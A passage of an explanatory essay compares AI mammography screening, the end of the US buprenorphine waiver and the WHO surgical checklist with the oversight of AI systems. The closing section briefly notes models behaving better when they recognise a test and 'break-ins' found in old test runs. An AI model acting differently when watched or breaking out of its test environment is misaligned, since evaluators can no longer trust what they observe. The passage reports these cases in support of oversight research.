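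More recalls could cancel that saving, because a radiologist spends about an hour on each woman who comes back for tests. Norway recalls 3.2 per cent of women, which takes 6.2 person-years. On Hovda and colleagues' figures, the saving would disappear if the recall rate rose to about 4.9 per cent. MASAI's recall rate was 8 per cent higher with AI. That difference could be due to chance, and it would add only about half a person-year of work in Norway. Some net saving therefore seems likely, but it would be small beside the 30 per cent shortfall of clinical radiologists in Britain that *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites. In Norway, the stronger reason to use AI may be that it finds more cancers.

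### The end of the buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine treats addiction to opioids such as heroin and fentanyl. Until January 2023, American clinicians needed special permission, called the X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction, and each could treat at most 30, 100 or 275 patients at a time. Many people believed these rules were keeping patients from treatment.

The number of prescribers rose quickly when the government abolished the waiver. Chua and colleagues analysed a database covering 92 per cent of filled prescriptions. They counted 53,600 prescribers at the end of 2023, 27 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Dayton Daily News. The number of patients filling prescriptions rose by about 2 per cent, to around 845,000.

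Those percentages imply about 11,400 more prescribers but only about 17,000 more patients, or about 1.5 for each new prescriber. The average number of patients per prescriber fell from about 20 to 16. If the waiver had been the main limit on treatment, the new prescribers should have taken on many patients who had been unable to find one. They didn't, which suggests that something else was limiting treatment in most of the country.

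Figures from before the change support the same conclusion. I.M. Matters' *Big barrier to buprenorphine removed* (2023) describes a study of nearly 56,000 clinicians who had the waiver. Only about half prescribed buprenorphine at all between February 2017 and April 2019. Those allowed to treat up to 275 patients typically had about 102, and those allowed to treat up to 30 typically had 3 or 4. Some clinicians were at their limit, and the change may have mattered a lot to them and their patients.

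State records match the national figures. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no jump in monthly prescriptions when the waiver ended and no change in the trend afterwards. A smaller reform in 2021, which relaxed the waiver's training requirement, had also done little. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* found that by May 2022 it had made no overall difference to the number of prescribers in the communities studied in Massachusetts and New York. In Kentucky the number was 3 per cent higher than the level projected from the earlier trend, and in Ohio it was 7 per cent lower.

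One year may be too short to judge. Chua told the Associated Press that a larger increase in patients could take longer, according to ABC News' *More doctors can prescribe a leading addiction treatment*. New prescribers may start with a few patients and take on more as they gain confidence. Michigan OPEN's *Buprenorphine Dispensing after Elimination of the Waiver Requirement* reports a modest increase in patients starting buprenorphine, but no significant effect on the total number taking it. These studies also compare periods without a group of states that kept the waiver, so they can't rule out that the total would have fallen if the waiver had stayed.

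The small response doesn't mean that America has enough addiction treatment. Buprenorphine can cause withdrawal symptoms in people who have been using fentanyl, which may deter some of them from taking it. Brendan Saloner of Johns Hopkins University wants the government to encourage or even compel hospitals to provide more treatment, which would address the problem of clinicians who are allowed to prescribe the drug but don't. Abolishing the waiver wasn't enough to produce a larger expansion, but it may still be necessary for one, because the old patient limits would have begun to restrict treatment once the other obstacles were smaller.

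### A checklist that nearly every hospital used

A safeguard can also be adopted almost everywhere and have little effect. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first cut and counting the sponges before the patient leaves. It is cheap and needs no additional staff, so staff shortages shouldn't limit its use.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, according to *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation of the world health organisation surgical safety*, and complications fell by about a third. Surgical teams carried out a set of six basic safety steps about a third of the time before the checklist was introduced and well over half the time afterwards.

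The government of Ontario, Canada, then required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists, and they reported using them in nearly all operations. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of these hospitals. The risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall in deaths of about a fifth to a slight rise, which rules out a halving of deaths but not a smaller benefit.

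One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less to gain, because their death rate before the checklist was already below the rate Haynes and colleagues recorded after it. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* suggests that checklists help most where care is not already of a high standard. The large Chilean hospital it studied had good standards for the country, and its patients still had almost 30 per cent lower odds of dying after the checklist was introduced.

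Another explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the steps listed. If the checklist halved deaths wherever teams used it as conscientiously as the first eight hospitals did, Ontario's fall of about 8 per cent would mean that only about one team in six used it that way. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that observers saw poor compliance in hospitals that had adopted a checklist. Tartaglia and Matos (2022), in *Surgical safety checklist*, also blame poor implementation for lost benefits.

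The original result may also be too high. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so part of the improvement could have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because they knew researchers were watching. Urbach and colleagues had no comparison hospitals either, but they studied ordinary use across a whole province.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* looked at nine systematic reviews of adult surgery and concluded that most studies find a benefit, but many of the reviews count the same studies. Most likely, the checklist works when it changes what a team does, and this happened less often in Ontario, either because teams were already taking the steps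 or because they only ticked the boxes. Somebody would have to watch the operations to find out which, because compliance forms can't distinguish between the two.

### How far the comparison with AI oversight holds

Lost follow-up is also a problem for AI evaluation. An evaluator's finding doesn't protect anyone until the company fixes the fault, just as a positive HPV test doesn't protect a woman until she is treated. METR and Redwood, for example, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring. Paying for more evaluators without paying anyone to check the repairs would leave the same gap as mailing out test kits without expanding the clinics.

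Health care's problem of adoption in name only also applies to AI review. A surgical team can tick a box without counting the sponges, and a programmer can approve code without reading it. The record is the same as if they had done the check. In both cases the organisation reports its own compliance and may not know whether the check was done. Planting known errors in the work under review and seeing whether reviewers catch them would reveal more than counting approvals.

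The nurse trials give some support to having less specialised people review AI cases. But the STRETCH nurses had written criteria for which patients they could treat, and they could refer the rest to a doctor. A company could write similar criteria for familiar harms such as threats of violence, but it would struggle to write them for a new kind of deception. Those cases would still go to the few specialists who might recognise it.

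The buprenorphine result suggests that loosening the rules on who may audit may not help much. Making it easier to qualify as an auditor would have done little in New York, where a shortage of auditors was apparently not the main limit. It could do more for frontier companies once Illinois requires audits in 2028, because they will then have to find an auditor.

Health programmes serve millions of people, whereas outside audits of frontier AI cover only a handful of companies. This makes the staffing problem easier, because a few hundred more auditors could transform the field, while a few hundred more nurses would hardly be noticed in a national health service. But having so few companies makes evidence much harder to get. If researchers randomly chose three of six developers for strict audits, there would be only 20 possible selections. Even if all three audited companies then had fewer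 serious incidents than the other three, luck alone would produce that pattern 1 time in 20. Case review doesn't have this problem, since a company could randomly assign millions of conversations to different kinds of review.

AI also changes faster than trials can measure its effects. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its final results nearly five years later. Breast cancer looked much the same throughout, so the results are still useful, although they apply to one version of one AI system. In a five-year trial of how well reviewers catch a chatbot's mistakes, the chatbot would be several generations old by the end. Findings about the reviewers themselves, such as how quickly they tire, should last longer.

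The health care results are a better guide to catching ordinary mistakes in AI than to catching faults that somebody has a reason to hide. A tumour doesn't look healthier because a radiologist is examining it, but an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a company may redact embarrassing information. Self-testing works in medicine partly because most people want a true answer, whereas a developer that tests its own model may lose money if the result is bad.

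Medicine also has a better way of counting what its checks miss. The MASAI researchers could find interval cancers because Swedish doctors report cancer diagnoses to a registry, whether or not screening found them. AI reviewers have no comparably complete record. Anthropic, for example, learned of its models' break-ins only by searching its own old test runs.
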